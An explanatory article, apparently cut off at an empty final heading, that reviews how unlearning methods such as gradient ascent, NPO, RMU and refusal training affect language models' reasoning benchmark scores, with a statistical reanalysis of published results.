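# Damage to step-by-step reasoning caused by knowledge unlearning

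## What unlearning does to a model and how its reasoning is tested

Knowledge unlearning changes a trained language model so that it stops producing chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. The knowledge may be one person's biography, the text of a novel, or a whole field such as virus engineering. Since 2025, several research groups have reported that unlearning also makes some models worse at problems that take many steps to solve, even when those problems are unrelated to the forgotten material.

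*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied a standard unlearning method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters that writes out its working before it answers. The aim was to remove hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about that knowledge fell from 75.7% to 30.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The method had mostly worked, but accuracy also fell on 500 competition mathematics problems that didn't depend on the hazardous knowledge, from 93.8% to 72.9%.

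### Why developers unlearn

One motive for unlearning is privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, as Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *SoK*. A model that has memorised someone's details stores them in its weights, so they cannot be deleted like a row in a database. Another motive is copyright: the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. The third is preventing misuse. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry to approximate hazardous knowledge, and Wang and colleagues drew their questions from this set. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can get around a model's refusals but cannot extract knowledge the model lacks. Retraining without the offending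 data would serve all three purposes, but for a large model it is far too expensive to repeat at every request.

### The objective

Nearly every method starts from two collections of text. The forget set, $D_f$, stands for the knowledge to remove. The retain set, $D_r$, holds examples on which the model's behaviour should stay as it was. Wang and colleagues write the common objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \gamma \, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

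where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss $\ell_f$ gets smaller as the model reproduces less of the forget set. The retain loss $\ell_r$ gets larger as the model's behaviour on the retain set deteriorates or drifts. The positive number $\gamma$ fixes the exchange rate between them: a high value protects the retained behaviour at the price of weaker forgetting, and at zero nothing protects it at all.

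The retain loss covers only the data in the retain set. Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a corpus of Wikipedia prose, so their objective did not measure whether the model could still solve equations. The model keeps that ability only if unlearning happens to change the weights behind it very little, so some later researchers put reasoning data in the retain set.

In principle, unlearning should produce the model that developers would have got by training without the forget set. For real web data, nobody has that model to compare with. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by inventing 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuning models on them. Because the authors are fictional, the fine-tuning data is the only source of knowledge about them, and training a second model without the authors to be forgotten takes little compute. TOFU and WMDP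 supply the forget sets for much of the work on this subject.

An unlearning method may delete knowledge or only stop the model from expressing it. Ren and colleagues classify methods by which of these they aim to do. They count gradient ascent and its variants as attempts at removal, and refusal training and representation misdirection as suppression. They also note that a growing body of research casts doubt on whether gradient ascent and its variants remove any knowledge.

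### The losses

In the formulas below, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being changed assigns to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability for the same text. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a set of examples.

Gradient ascent (GA) is ordinary training run backwards. Training lowers the model's prediction loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, on its data; GA raises that loss on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write this as a quantity to minimise:

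$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

If the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.9, the logarithm is about −0.1. At 0.01 it is −4.6, and at 0.0001 it is −9.2. The logarithm has no lower bound, so GA can keep lowering the loss long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and the weights can diverge. GA on its own has no retain term.

Gradient difference adds one, in the form of ordinary training on the retain set:

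$$L_{GD} = L_{GA} - \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Maini and colleagues draw one retain example at random for each forget example, so the amount of computation is proportional to the size of the forget set. A short run therefore uses only a small part of a large retain set.

The KL variant keeps the GA term but ties the model to its former self on the retain set:

$$L_{KL} = L_{GA} + \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x_{<i}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)\right]$$

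Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. At each position $i$ in a retain text, the penalty compares the original model's probability distribution over the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the current model's. The KL variant therefore penalizes changes to the probabilities of all possible next tokens, whereas gradient difference only trains the model to keep the token that actually appears in the text likely.

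Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a repair of GA. Zhang and colleagues started from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and dropped the better answer. The forget text remains as the worse one:

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

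The fraction starts at 1 because the two models are initially identical. As the model unlearns, the fraction and the loss both approach 0, which is the lowest the loss can go, and the weight updates shrink. The constant $\beta$ controls how soon they shrink, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO reduces to GA. Researchers often add a retain loss to NPO as well.

Refusal training gives the model something to put in place of the forgotten answer:

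$$L_{IDK} = -\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_{IDK} \mid x)\right]$$

Here $y_{IDK}$ is some version of "I don't know". Maini and colleagues used a hundred different wordings. Both terms are ordinary training losses, so the method uses no gradient ascent. Researchers usually call it "preference optimization" or PO, which is confusing because the formula doesn't express a preference between two answers and has little in common with NPO.

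Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and leaves its output probabilities to follow. Write $M_\theta(x)$ for the activations at one chosen layer when the model reads $x$, and $M_0(x)$ for those of the original model. In the form that Wang and colleagues use, the two parts of the loss are

$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2\right], \qquad \ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\lVert M_\theta(x) - M_0(x) \rVert^2\right]$$

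with $u$ a random vector and $c$ a number that sets its length. On forget text the loss drags the activations towards a point that has no meaning to the later layers. On retain text it holds them where they were. An early version of the WMDP paper described a close relative, CUT, in which Li and colleagues steered activations along a direction running from "expert" to "novice" in the hazardous subject. RMU uses a random direction.

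*Replay What Matters* (2026) still includes gradient difference, the KL variant, refusal training and NPO among its baselines. Results obtained with these methods are hard to compare for two reasons. First, the choice of method tends to follow the choice of forget set. RMU is the usual method for WMDP, while the GA family and refusal training are more common on TOFU, so a difference between two studies may come from either the method or the forget set. Second, researchers choose the learning rate, number of passes, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $c$, and depending on these settings, the same method can leave a model nearly untouched or severely damage it.

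### Reasoning models and their traces

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are well-known early examples. Unlearning requires access to the weights, and most experiments use small open models that DeepSeek "distilled" from R1 by further training existing Llama or Qwen models on R1's written solutions.

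The intermediate steps sit between two special tokens, an opening and a closing think tag. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) calls the text between them the reasoning trace. *GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a complete output into four parts: the trace, the closing tag, the final answer, and a token that ends the text. The model generates all four by predicting one token at a time from everything before it, so it has to predict the closing tag at the right moment. If it never does, the output runs on until it hits a length limit, and there is no answer to grade. Output that loops, turns incoherent or never ends is generally called reasoning collapse.

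Wang and colleagues show how two related models answer a virology question from WMDP. The ordinary model, Qwen2.5-14B, gives only an option. The reasoning model first states what it needs to work out, interrupts itself with "wait" and "but", goes through what it can recall about the protein in question, and then gives a letter. Researchers call such words reflection tokens, and they mark where the model reconsiders a step or switches to another approach. They are also a large part of why reasoning traces get so long. A line of algebra can take several dozen tokens, and a model that restates a problem, tries a method, abandons it, tries another and then checks the result may write a hundred such lines, using thousands of tokens to reach an answer that is a single number.

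Writing out the steps helps a model reach the right answer. In an early experiment from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters to solve school arithmetic problems. It got 20.6% right when it wrote a solution first and 5.2% when it answered directly. Ordinary language models can also write out their steps, typically after a prompt with a few worked examples, but their solutions tend to be much shorter.

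The formulas above do not specify whether $y$ is the trace, the answer, or both. *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) adds traces to the TOFU questions and applies GA, gradient difference and the KL variant to the trace and answer together, to the answer alone, and to the trace alone. When the trace is included, it supplies most of the tokens. Yan and colleagues therefore average over the trace and the answer separately, so that the trace does not dominate the loss.

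### The tests

Researchers measure the damage by running the same public benchmarks before and after unlearning. Most of these benchmarks are now too easy for the strongest models of 2026, but they can still show a drop in the scores of the open models that unlearning studies use. Yan and colleagues used four of these benchmarks in September 2026.

GSM8K is the easiest of the mathematics tests. Cobbe and colleagues had people write 8,500 school word problems, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and set aside about a thousand for testing. In one, a baker makes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solver must find that there are 8 dozen cookies, that this makes 96, and that each person gets 6. MATH-500 is much harder. It comes from MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems that, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination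 Detection* (2026), covers seven subjects at five levels of difficulty. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved most of MATH's test problems into their training data and kept the remaining 500 for evaluation. AIME 2024 is harder still. It consists of 30 problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999.

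On all three tests, the model writes a solution and a program checks only the final answer, not the steps. Lightman and colleagues point out that a solution with faulty reasoning therefore passes if its final answer is correct. The program also gives the same score of zero to a wrong calculation and to a reasoning trace that never ended.

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) covers a wider range, with 23 tasks on which earlier language models had failed to beat the average human rater. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports a total of 6,511 questions. Some papers give the number of tasks as 27 because they count different sizes of the same task separately, such as putting three, five or seven objects in order. Evaluators commonly show the model three worked examples and let it write out its steps. BBH tests some world knowledge as well as reasoning. *Effectiveness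 of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025) adopts a grouping with four categories, one of which is the use of world knowledge and includes tasks on sport and films.

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Unlearning studies classify it as a reasoning benchmark, and reasoning models do write a trace before answering, but many of the questions can't be answered by reasoning alone because they require specialist facts. If a model's GPQA score falls after it unlearns hazardous biology, the drop could therefore come from lost knowledge or from damaged reasoning.

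MMLU, the usual measure of general knowledge, was also meant to test problem solving. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, from law and history to college mathematics. The prompt ends with "Answer:" and the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, so the model writes no working. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that models of the day could know a procedure but fail to apply it. GPT-3, for example, could state the standard order of operations in arithmetic but completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3.

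*TriviaQA* comes closer to testing plain factual recall. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered 95,000 questions and answers written by trivia enthusiasts and paired them with documents that a system could search for the answer. Without the documents, the model has to produce a short answer from memory.

| Test | Questions | Score from guessing | What the model must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
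| GSM8K | about 1,000 (1,319 in the released file) | near 0% | a written solution ending in a number |
| MATH-500 | 500 | near 0% | a written solution ending in a number or expression |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.1% | a written solution ending in a whole number |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 25% | one of four options, after a trace if it is a reasoning model |
| BBH | 6,511 | depends on the task: 50% for true-or-false, near 0% for arithmetic | an option or a short exact answer, usually after written steps |
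| MMLU | about 14,000 | 25% | one of four options, usually with no written steps |
| TriviaQA | 95,000 in all, of which studies use a part | near 0% | a few words |

The last two columns matter for any claim that reasoning suffers more than recall. A model that has lost everything still scores about 25% on MMLU when the evaluator reads off letter probabilities, but it scores zero on MATH-500, so a twenty-point fall means different things on the two tests. The tests also differ in how much text the model must produce, from one token on MMLU to possibly thousands on MATH-500. If unlearning makes a model slightly more likely to make a mistake at each token, its MATH-500 score will fall and its MMLU score will barely change, even if nothing specific to reasoning has broken. TriviaQA helps somewhat because it tests only recall and a model that has lost everything would score close to zero, but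 its answers are also very short.

The size of a benchmark also affects how much a drop in score means. Each problem on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points. If a model has an even chance of solving each problem, luck alone moves its score on a single run by about nine points in either direction, and only repeated runs reduce that variation. On MATH-500, the score of a model that solves nine problems in ten varies by little more than one point. A five-point drop therefore deserves attention on MATH-500 but not in a single run of AIME.

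## Benchmark scores of reasoning models before and after unlearning

The 21-point fall on MATH-500 after the removal of hazardous knowledge was in one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Wang and colleagues also applied RMU to a second reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and its MATH-500 score went from 86.0% to 86.4%. RMU worked equally well on both models, leaving accuracy on the hazardous questions at 30.6% for the Qwen model and 30.7% for the Llama model. A difference in the amount of forgetting therefore cannot explain why only the Qwen model got worse at mathematics.

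### Removing hazardous knowledge

Wang and colleagues averaged AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond into one reasoning score and used MMLU to measure general knowledge. On the Qwen model, the reasoning average fell by 16.8 points and MMLU by 5.1. On the Llama model, MMLU fell more, by 7.0 points, while the reasoning average fell by 3.3.

Because the tests differ in their starting scores and chance levels, a fairer measure than points is the share of the above-chance score that disappears:

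$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{before} - \text{after}}{\text{before} - \text{chance}}$$

For the reasoning average, chance works out at about 8.4%, nearly all of it from GPQA Diamond.

| Model and test | Before | After RMU | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, AIME 2024 | 53.33% | 33.30% | 38% |
| Qwen-14B, MATH-500 | 93.80% | 72.85% | 22% |
| Qwen-14B, GPQA Diamond | 50.00% | 40.50% | 38% |
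| Qwen-14B, reasoning average | 65.71% | 48.88% | 29% |
| Qwen-14B, MMLU | 73.35% | 68.22% | 11% |
| Llama-8B, AIME 2024 | 33.33% | 26.00% | 22% |
| Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 86.00% | 86.40% | none |
| Llama-8B, GPQA Diamond | 38.88% | 36.00% | 21% |
| Llama-8B, reasoning average | 52.74% | 49.47% | 7% |
| Llama-8B, MMLU | 53.00% | 46.00% | 25% |

Before correcting for guessing, the Qwen model lost 26% of its reasoning score and 7% of its MMLU score, while the Llama model lost 6% and 13%. The correction changes the ratios between these losses. With it, the Qwen model's reasoning loss is a little under three times its knowledge loss, and the Llama model's knowledge loss is more than three times its reasoning loss. Because the study's two models show opposite patterns, its results can't establish which is typical.

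It is also unclear why the two models differ. One is larger, they come from different families, and RMU may have run with different settings on each. Wang and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 and values of $\gamma$ from 1 to 10, but they don't report which values they chose. The retain set did little to protect reasoning in either model. It consisted of WikiText examples cut or padded to 512 tokens, so the retain loss never covered anything as long as a full reasoning trace.

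A second experiment in the same paper used forget data from STAR-1, a safety data set of just over a thousand prompts with reasoning traces, with the aim of making the models respond more safely to harmful requests. RMU again cut the Qwen model's reasoning average, to 47.0%, and left its MMLU score at 68.4%. Its MATH-500 score was 72.2%, within a point of its score after the removal of hazardous knowledge. The Llama model again kept its reasoning average (51.5%) and lost some MMLU performance (50.1%). Each model showed a similar pattern with two quite different forget sets, which makes a fluke less likely and suggests that the damage depends more on the model and the way RMU changes it than on the particular knowledge removed.

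### Which drops exceed the noise

AIME 2024 shows the largest drop in the table in relative terms, and it is also the least reliable test. If a model has probability $p$ of solving each of $n$ problems, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the standard error of the difference between two scores is $\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$. On AIME's 30 problems, the Qwen model's 53.3% has a standard error of 9.1 points and its 33.3% has one of 8.6, so the difference has one of 12.5. The observed drop of 20 points, six problems, is 1.6 times that. Luck alone would produce a difference at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in nine. A common rule of thumb asks for two standard errors, which on this test means a drop of roughly 25 points.

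| Test | Problems | Qwen-14B: drop ± standard error | Llama-8B: drop ± standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 ± 12.5 | 7.3 ± 11.8 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 21.0 ± 2.3 | −0.4 ± 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 9.5 ± 5.0 | 2.9 ± 4.9 |
| Reasoning average | – | 16.8 ± 4.6 | 3.3 ± 4.3 |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 5.1 ± 0.5 | 7.0 ± 0.6 |

Unlearning damaged the Qwen model's reasoning. The evidence is mostly its MATH-500 score, which dropped by nine standard errors, while its GPQA Diamond score dropped by just under two. The model also lost more on reasoning than on MMLU. Its reasoning average fell by 11.7 points more than its MMLU score, or about two and a half standard errors, and its MATH-500 score fell by 15.9 points more, or about seven standard errors.

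On the Llama model, no reasoning score changed by more than its standard error, while the MMLU score fell by twelve standard errors. A five-point loss would have shown up on MATH-500, but serious damage could have gone undetected on AIME and GPQA Diamond. "No detectable loss in mathematics" therefore describes the results more accurately than "no loss in reasoning".

These error bars are rough. Both versions of a model attempt the same problems, and comparing them problem by problem would usually give a smaller error, but the paper doesn't include results for individual problems. Wang and colleagues also don't state how many times they ran each test. An AIME score of 26.00% would be 7.8 problems out of 30, so at least some entries are probably averages over repeated runs, which would also make the true error smaller. However, the formula leaves out the randomness of unlearning itself, which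 would make the true error larger. RMU draws a random vector, and another draw might leave a model with a different score. The STAR-1 experiment is the only partial check on this variation.

Papers on unlearning seldom divide score differences by their standard errors, though the calculation is quick. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) does this when comparing two unlearned versions of an ordinary 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A drop of 3.7 points on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, is only 0.67 standard errors, although it would look like the one clear loss in the table if that column were left out.

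### Choosing an option and writing a solution

Wang and colleagues also applied NPO to the Qwen model, which then scored zero on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. They don't report its MMLU score, its accuracy on the hazardous questions or its training settings. The zeros therefore can't be compared with the model's performance on general knowledge or hazardous questions, and too high a learning rate could have caused them.

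Random guessing on GPQA Diamond would get about 50 of the 198 questions right, so the NPO model, which scored zero, must have almost never produced an answer that the grader could read. Its zeros on the mathematics tests probably have the same cause. If so, they reflect a loss of usable text and don't show whether the model could still reason.

MMLU can miss this kind of failure completely. In an ablation of R²MU, Wang and colleagues' extension of RMU to reasoning traces, the Llama model scored zero on all three reasoning tests but 45.6% on MMLU, against 46.0% after plain RMU. The model could not give readable answers on GPQA Diamond, even though its questions have four options, like MMLU's. MMLU probably misses the failure because, as evaluators usually run it, it doesn't require the model to write anything.

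A small calculation shows how far this could go towards explaining the Qwen result. Suppose that unlearning gives the model, at every token, a small extra probability $\varepsilon$ of a slip from which it doesn't recover. If a solution takes $T$ tokens, accuracy becomes

$$a_{\text{after}} = a_{\text{before}} \, (1-\varepsilon)^T$$

A per-token error rate $\varepsilon$ of about one in 12,000 is enough to lower the MATH-500 score from 93.8% to 72.9% when traces are 3,000 tokens long. With one-token answers, the same $\varepsilon$ would lower the score by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A model with the same fault would do just as badly at copying a 3,000-token document without a mistake.

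This is surely a simplification, since reasoning models notice and correct some of their errors and the risk probably varies from token to token. Still, a very small fault in text generation could explain the Qwen model's entire loss on MATH-500. The relative loss is larger on AIME, which fits this explanation because harder problems tend to need longer traces, but the AIME figure is too noisy to be strong evidence.

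Wang and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to RMU that lowers the probability of reflection tokens such as "wait" and "but" after stretches of forget text, to keep hazardous knowledge out of the trace. The penalty failed to do that, and it lowered MATH-500 scores by a further 6 points on both models, to 80.0% for the Llama model and 66.6% for the Qwen model. Each drop is between two and three standard errors. MMLU rose slightly on both models. Interfering with how a model writes can evidently harm long solutions without reducing multiple-choice accuracy.

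The Llama model's MMLU score fell by seven points while its written mathematics held steady, so MMLU can detect some damage, and something other than text generation must have suffered. The model may have lost knowledge close to the forget set. MMLU includes questions on virology, college biology and computer security, and a method that removes hazardous biology could easily remove some harmless biology too. A breakdown by subject would show whether the loss is in those subjects, but Wang and colleagues give only the overall score.

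The RMU scores were reported without two checks that could help distinguish damage to reasoning from damage to text generation. One is to ask for long answers that need recall but no reasoning, such as a detailed account of a familiar historical event, and check their facts. The other is to report what fraction of the failed responses to mathematics problems gave a wrong answer and what fraction never ended.

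### Removing facts about people

Work on removing facts about people has mostly used R-TOFU, a version of the TOFU questions with reasoning traces. To build it, Yoon and colleagues needed traces about invented authors that read like a reasoning model's own. They had GPT-4o rewrite each TOFU question to ask about one of 200 well-known real authors, then collected DeepSeek-R1's traces as it answered the 4,000 rewritten questions. GPT-4o then wrote a trace for each original question, using the matching trace about a real author as a style guide.

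Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the result and then unlearned 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. To check what else the model had lost, they computed a utility score on questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general world facts. It combines four measurements of the answers:

- how many of the words in the correct answer appear in the model's answer (ROUGE-L recall)
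- how similar in meaning the answers before and after unlearning are
- whether the model's answer logically implies the correct one, according to a separate language model
- how varied the words are, which catches repetitive output

The utility score is the harmonic mean of these measurements, $n / \sum_i (1/x_i)$, which a single low value lowers more than it lowers the ordinary average. For example, three measurements of 0.9 and one of 0.3 have an average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.6.

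Yoon and colleagues tried GA, gradient difference, the KL variant and refusal training, each applied in three ways to the trace and the answer. Utility after unlearning stayed between 0.60 and 0.73 in all 36 cases. They conclude that their best form of refusal training, in which the model reasons its way to "I don't know", works "without impairing reasoning ability". But the utility score measures only factual recall and text quality. Its questions include no arithmetic or logic puzzles, and none takes more than a step or two to answer, so the score cannot show whether unlearning impaired reasoning.

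Maccoby and Wang later reran these methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a utility score built in the same way. The score started at 0.787. It stayed at or above 0.757 under GA and 0.702 under gradient difference, but fell to between 0.63 and 0.66 under refusal training. These results rank the methods by their damage to recall and fluency, as the score again includes no mathematics.

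### Arithmetic scores of zero on R-TOFU

*CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026), which proposes replacing the reasoning trace with a counterfactual one, adds GSM8K and MMLU to the R-TOFU evaluation. It also reports perplexity on WikiText, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary prose. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among 15 equally likely words.

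Before any unlearning, the fine-tuned model that Yoon and colleagues released as the starting point for R-TOFU experiments scored zero on GSM8K. Its MMLU score was 23.6%, slightly below chance, and its perplexity was 603. The DeepSeek model it derives from scored 61.6% on GSM8K and 53.2% on MMLU, with a perplexity of 15. Fine-tuning on the biographies of invented authors had evidently severely damaged the model, but R-TOFU's own measurements did not show this because the model answered questions about those authors well.

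Li, Chen and Ding list the same ROUGE scores for the released model as Yoon and colleagues reported for theirs, so the published R-TOFU results presumably came from the released model. If so, those experiments started with a model that could no longer do school arithmetic, and a GSM8K test after unlearning would not have detected any further damage.

Li, Chen and Ding therefore trained their own starting model. They used the same learning rate as Yoon and colleagues and made 15 passes over the data instead of 10, yet their model still scored 61.7% on GSM8K. They don't explain what went wrong with the released model. The table gives their results after removing 1% of the authors.

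| Model | R-TOFU utility | GSM8K | MMLU | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released R-TOFU model, no unlearning | not reported | 0% | 23.6% | 603 |
| Li, Chen and Ding's own model, no unlearning | 0.72 | 61.7% | 51.9% | 52 |
| GA | 0.34 | 0% | 23.8% | 4,154 |
| Gradient difference | 0.29 | 0% | 23.7% | 4,398 |
| NPO | 0.65 | 0% | 23.7% | 883 |
| Refusal training, trace and answer replaced | 0.21 | 0% | 23.6% | 587 |
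| Refusal training, only the answer replaced | 0.54 | 0% | 23.3% | 547 |
| Refusal training, with reasoning towards the refusal | 0.49 | 0% | 23.4% | 484 |

When Li, Chen and Ding removed 5% or 10% of the authors, models trained with NPO or any of the three kinds of refusal training again scored zero on GSM8K and between 23% and 24% on MMLU. They reported no benchmark results for GA and gradient difference, both of which had a utility score of zero.

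GSM8K fell by 62 points and MMLU by 28, which left both scores at the floor. After correcting for guessing, the loss is 100% on both, so the larger point drop on GSM8K is not evidence that reasoning suffers more. Ranking the two losses would require a milder treatment that left both scores between the floor and their starting values.

There is also some doubt about which model these runs started from. Li, Chen and Ding write that they used their own starting model in all later experiments. According to their appendix, the GA, NPO and refusal runs lasted at most five passes, with three learning rates from 0.000002 to 0.00001, and the best run was picked by validation performance, but the appendix doesn't name the starting model. The NPO and refusal scores look very much like those of the released model. The matching MMLU scores are weak evidence that the runs started from it, since any model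 that can no longer tell the options apart will score near 25%. The perplexities are stronger evidence because across all three forget-set sizes they lie between 484 and 883, around the released model's 603 and far from the 52 of Li, Chen and Ding's own model.

Refusal training on 1% of the authors uses 40 forget questions, plus ordinary training on retained ones. It would be surprising if that took a healthy model from 62% to zero on GSM8K and made it roughly ten times worse at predicting prose. If the runs began from the released model by mistake, GSM8K was already at zero and the rows don't show whether unlearning did any damage. If they began from the healthy model, the methods caused the drop. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which model was used, so the zeros shouldn't count as evidence that these methods damage reasoning until someone repeats the runs from a known starting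 point.

In the NPO row, a model with an R-TOFU utility of 0.65 scores zero on GSM8K, so a good utility score doesn't mean a model can still do arithmetic. This holds whichever model NPO was applied to.

Another experiment by Li, Chen and Ding avoids the doubtful starting model. They took 260 questions about real public figures that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B could already answer, without fine-tuning it first, and split them evenly into a forget set and a retain set. Accuracy on the retain set was 79% before unlearning. It fell to 37% with GA, 45% with gradient difference and 23% with NPO, and to between 10% and 50% with the three kinds of refusal training. With about 130 questions, the standard error is around four points, so all of these losses are much larger than sampling noise.

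Factual recall clearly gets much worse, at least for facts of the same kind as the forgotten ones. Some of the refusal-trained models' losses may be excessive refusal, since an unnecessary "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer. Li, Chen and Ding did not test mathematics in this experiment, but they report that the model no longer had a working reasoning trace after either GA or NPO. They found similar results with a newer model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy on retained questions fell from 78% to 59% with GA, 47% with NPO and 0% with the refusal training that includes reasoning.

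### Larger and newer models

All of these experiments used small models. Yoon and colleagues used models with 8 billion parameters, as did Li, Chen and Ding, while Maccoby and Wang used models with 7 and 8 billion. Wang and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion. In September 2026, Yan and colleagues also went up to 14 billion, using the same DeepSeek distillations from early 2025. Nobody appears to have published reasoning scores before and after unlearning for a larger reasoning model. The strongest open models are many times that size, and it is unknown whether the damage grows or shrinks with scale.

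*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that gradient-based unlearning methods lowered a score for retained reasoning ability on every part of its benchmark, which tests models that handle both images and text.

The best available numbers for a model released in 2026 come from *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a model can rediscover an algorithm after unlearning it. The study covers 20 algorithms, including Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, and uses a separate unlearned copy of each model for each algorithm. Two of the models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B, are reasoning models. Google released Gemma-4-12B in 2026.

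The method first trains the model to refuse questions about the algorithm, then applies reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and another language model gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is readable and reveals nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. The retain set consists of mathematics and programming problems, so conditions were about as favourable to reasoning as possible.

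Even so, Gemma's average score on AIME 2025, the following year's set of 30 problems, fell from 82.2% to 68.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, it fell from 71.8% to 65.8%. The damage varied a lot with the algorithm forgotten. Gemma still scored 76.7% on AIME after forgetting Prim's algorithm, which finds the links with the lowest total weight that connect a set of points, but scored 45.6% after forgetting how to invert the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a step in some compression programs. The Qwen model lost less, falling from 81.3% to 77.1% on AIME and from 55.2% to 49.6% on LiveCodeBench.

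These results appear to show damage to reasoning even though the retain set was full of reasoning problems, but a control experiment in the same paper makes them harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues also tested the models with their weights unchanged, only preventing them from writing the tokens that begin an algorithm's name.

| Model | AIME 2025, original | Average after unlearning | Average with names blocked |
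|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 81.3% | 77.1% | 72.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82.2% | 68.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.3% | not tried | 93.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81.7% | not tried | 81.5% |

Blocking a few dozen tokens lowered Gemma-4-12B's AIME score as much as changing its weights did. Perhaps the blocking itself does harm. The blocked tokens for Dijkstra's algorithm on the Qwen model include the single capital letters B, D, E, F, K and V, which a model may well need for a geometry problem. Or the original score of 82.2% may have been high by chance. The AIME scores of the altered models are all whole multiples of one ninetieth, which suggests three attempts at each of the 30 problems and a standard error of about four points for any one score. All 40 altered versions of Gemma-4-12B scored below the original. This would probably happen if unlearning and blocking both did damage, but a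 lucky original score would also have widened the gap.

Qwen's starting score of 81.3% is not a multiple of one ninetieth, so Zhao and colleagues may have measured it under different conditions or taken it from elsewhere. Given that uncertainty, the four-point drop is too small to attribute to unlearning with confidence. Zhao and colleagues also trained only one unlearned copy for each model and algorithm, and they did not test general factual recall. Without that test, we can't tell whether reasoning suffered more than knowledge did, even if the whole 14-point drop on Gemma is real. The two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, kept their AIME scores when Zhao and colleagues blocked the names, but this did not involve changing the models' weights.

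## Benchmark scores of ordinary language models before and after unlearning

The scores of ordinary language models can help show whether unlearning damages the ability to reason or mainly makes text generation a little less reliable at every token. If it damages reasoning, their scores on BBH and GSM8K should fall too. If it mainly makes generation less reliable, their scores should fall much less than those of reasoning models, because ordinary models write much shorter solutions.

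### Reasoning and recall in the same models

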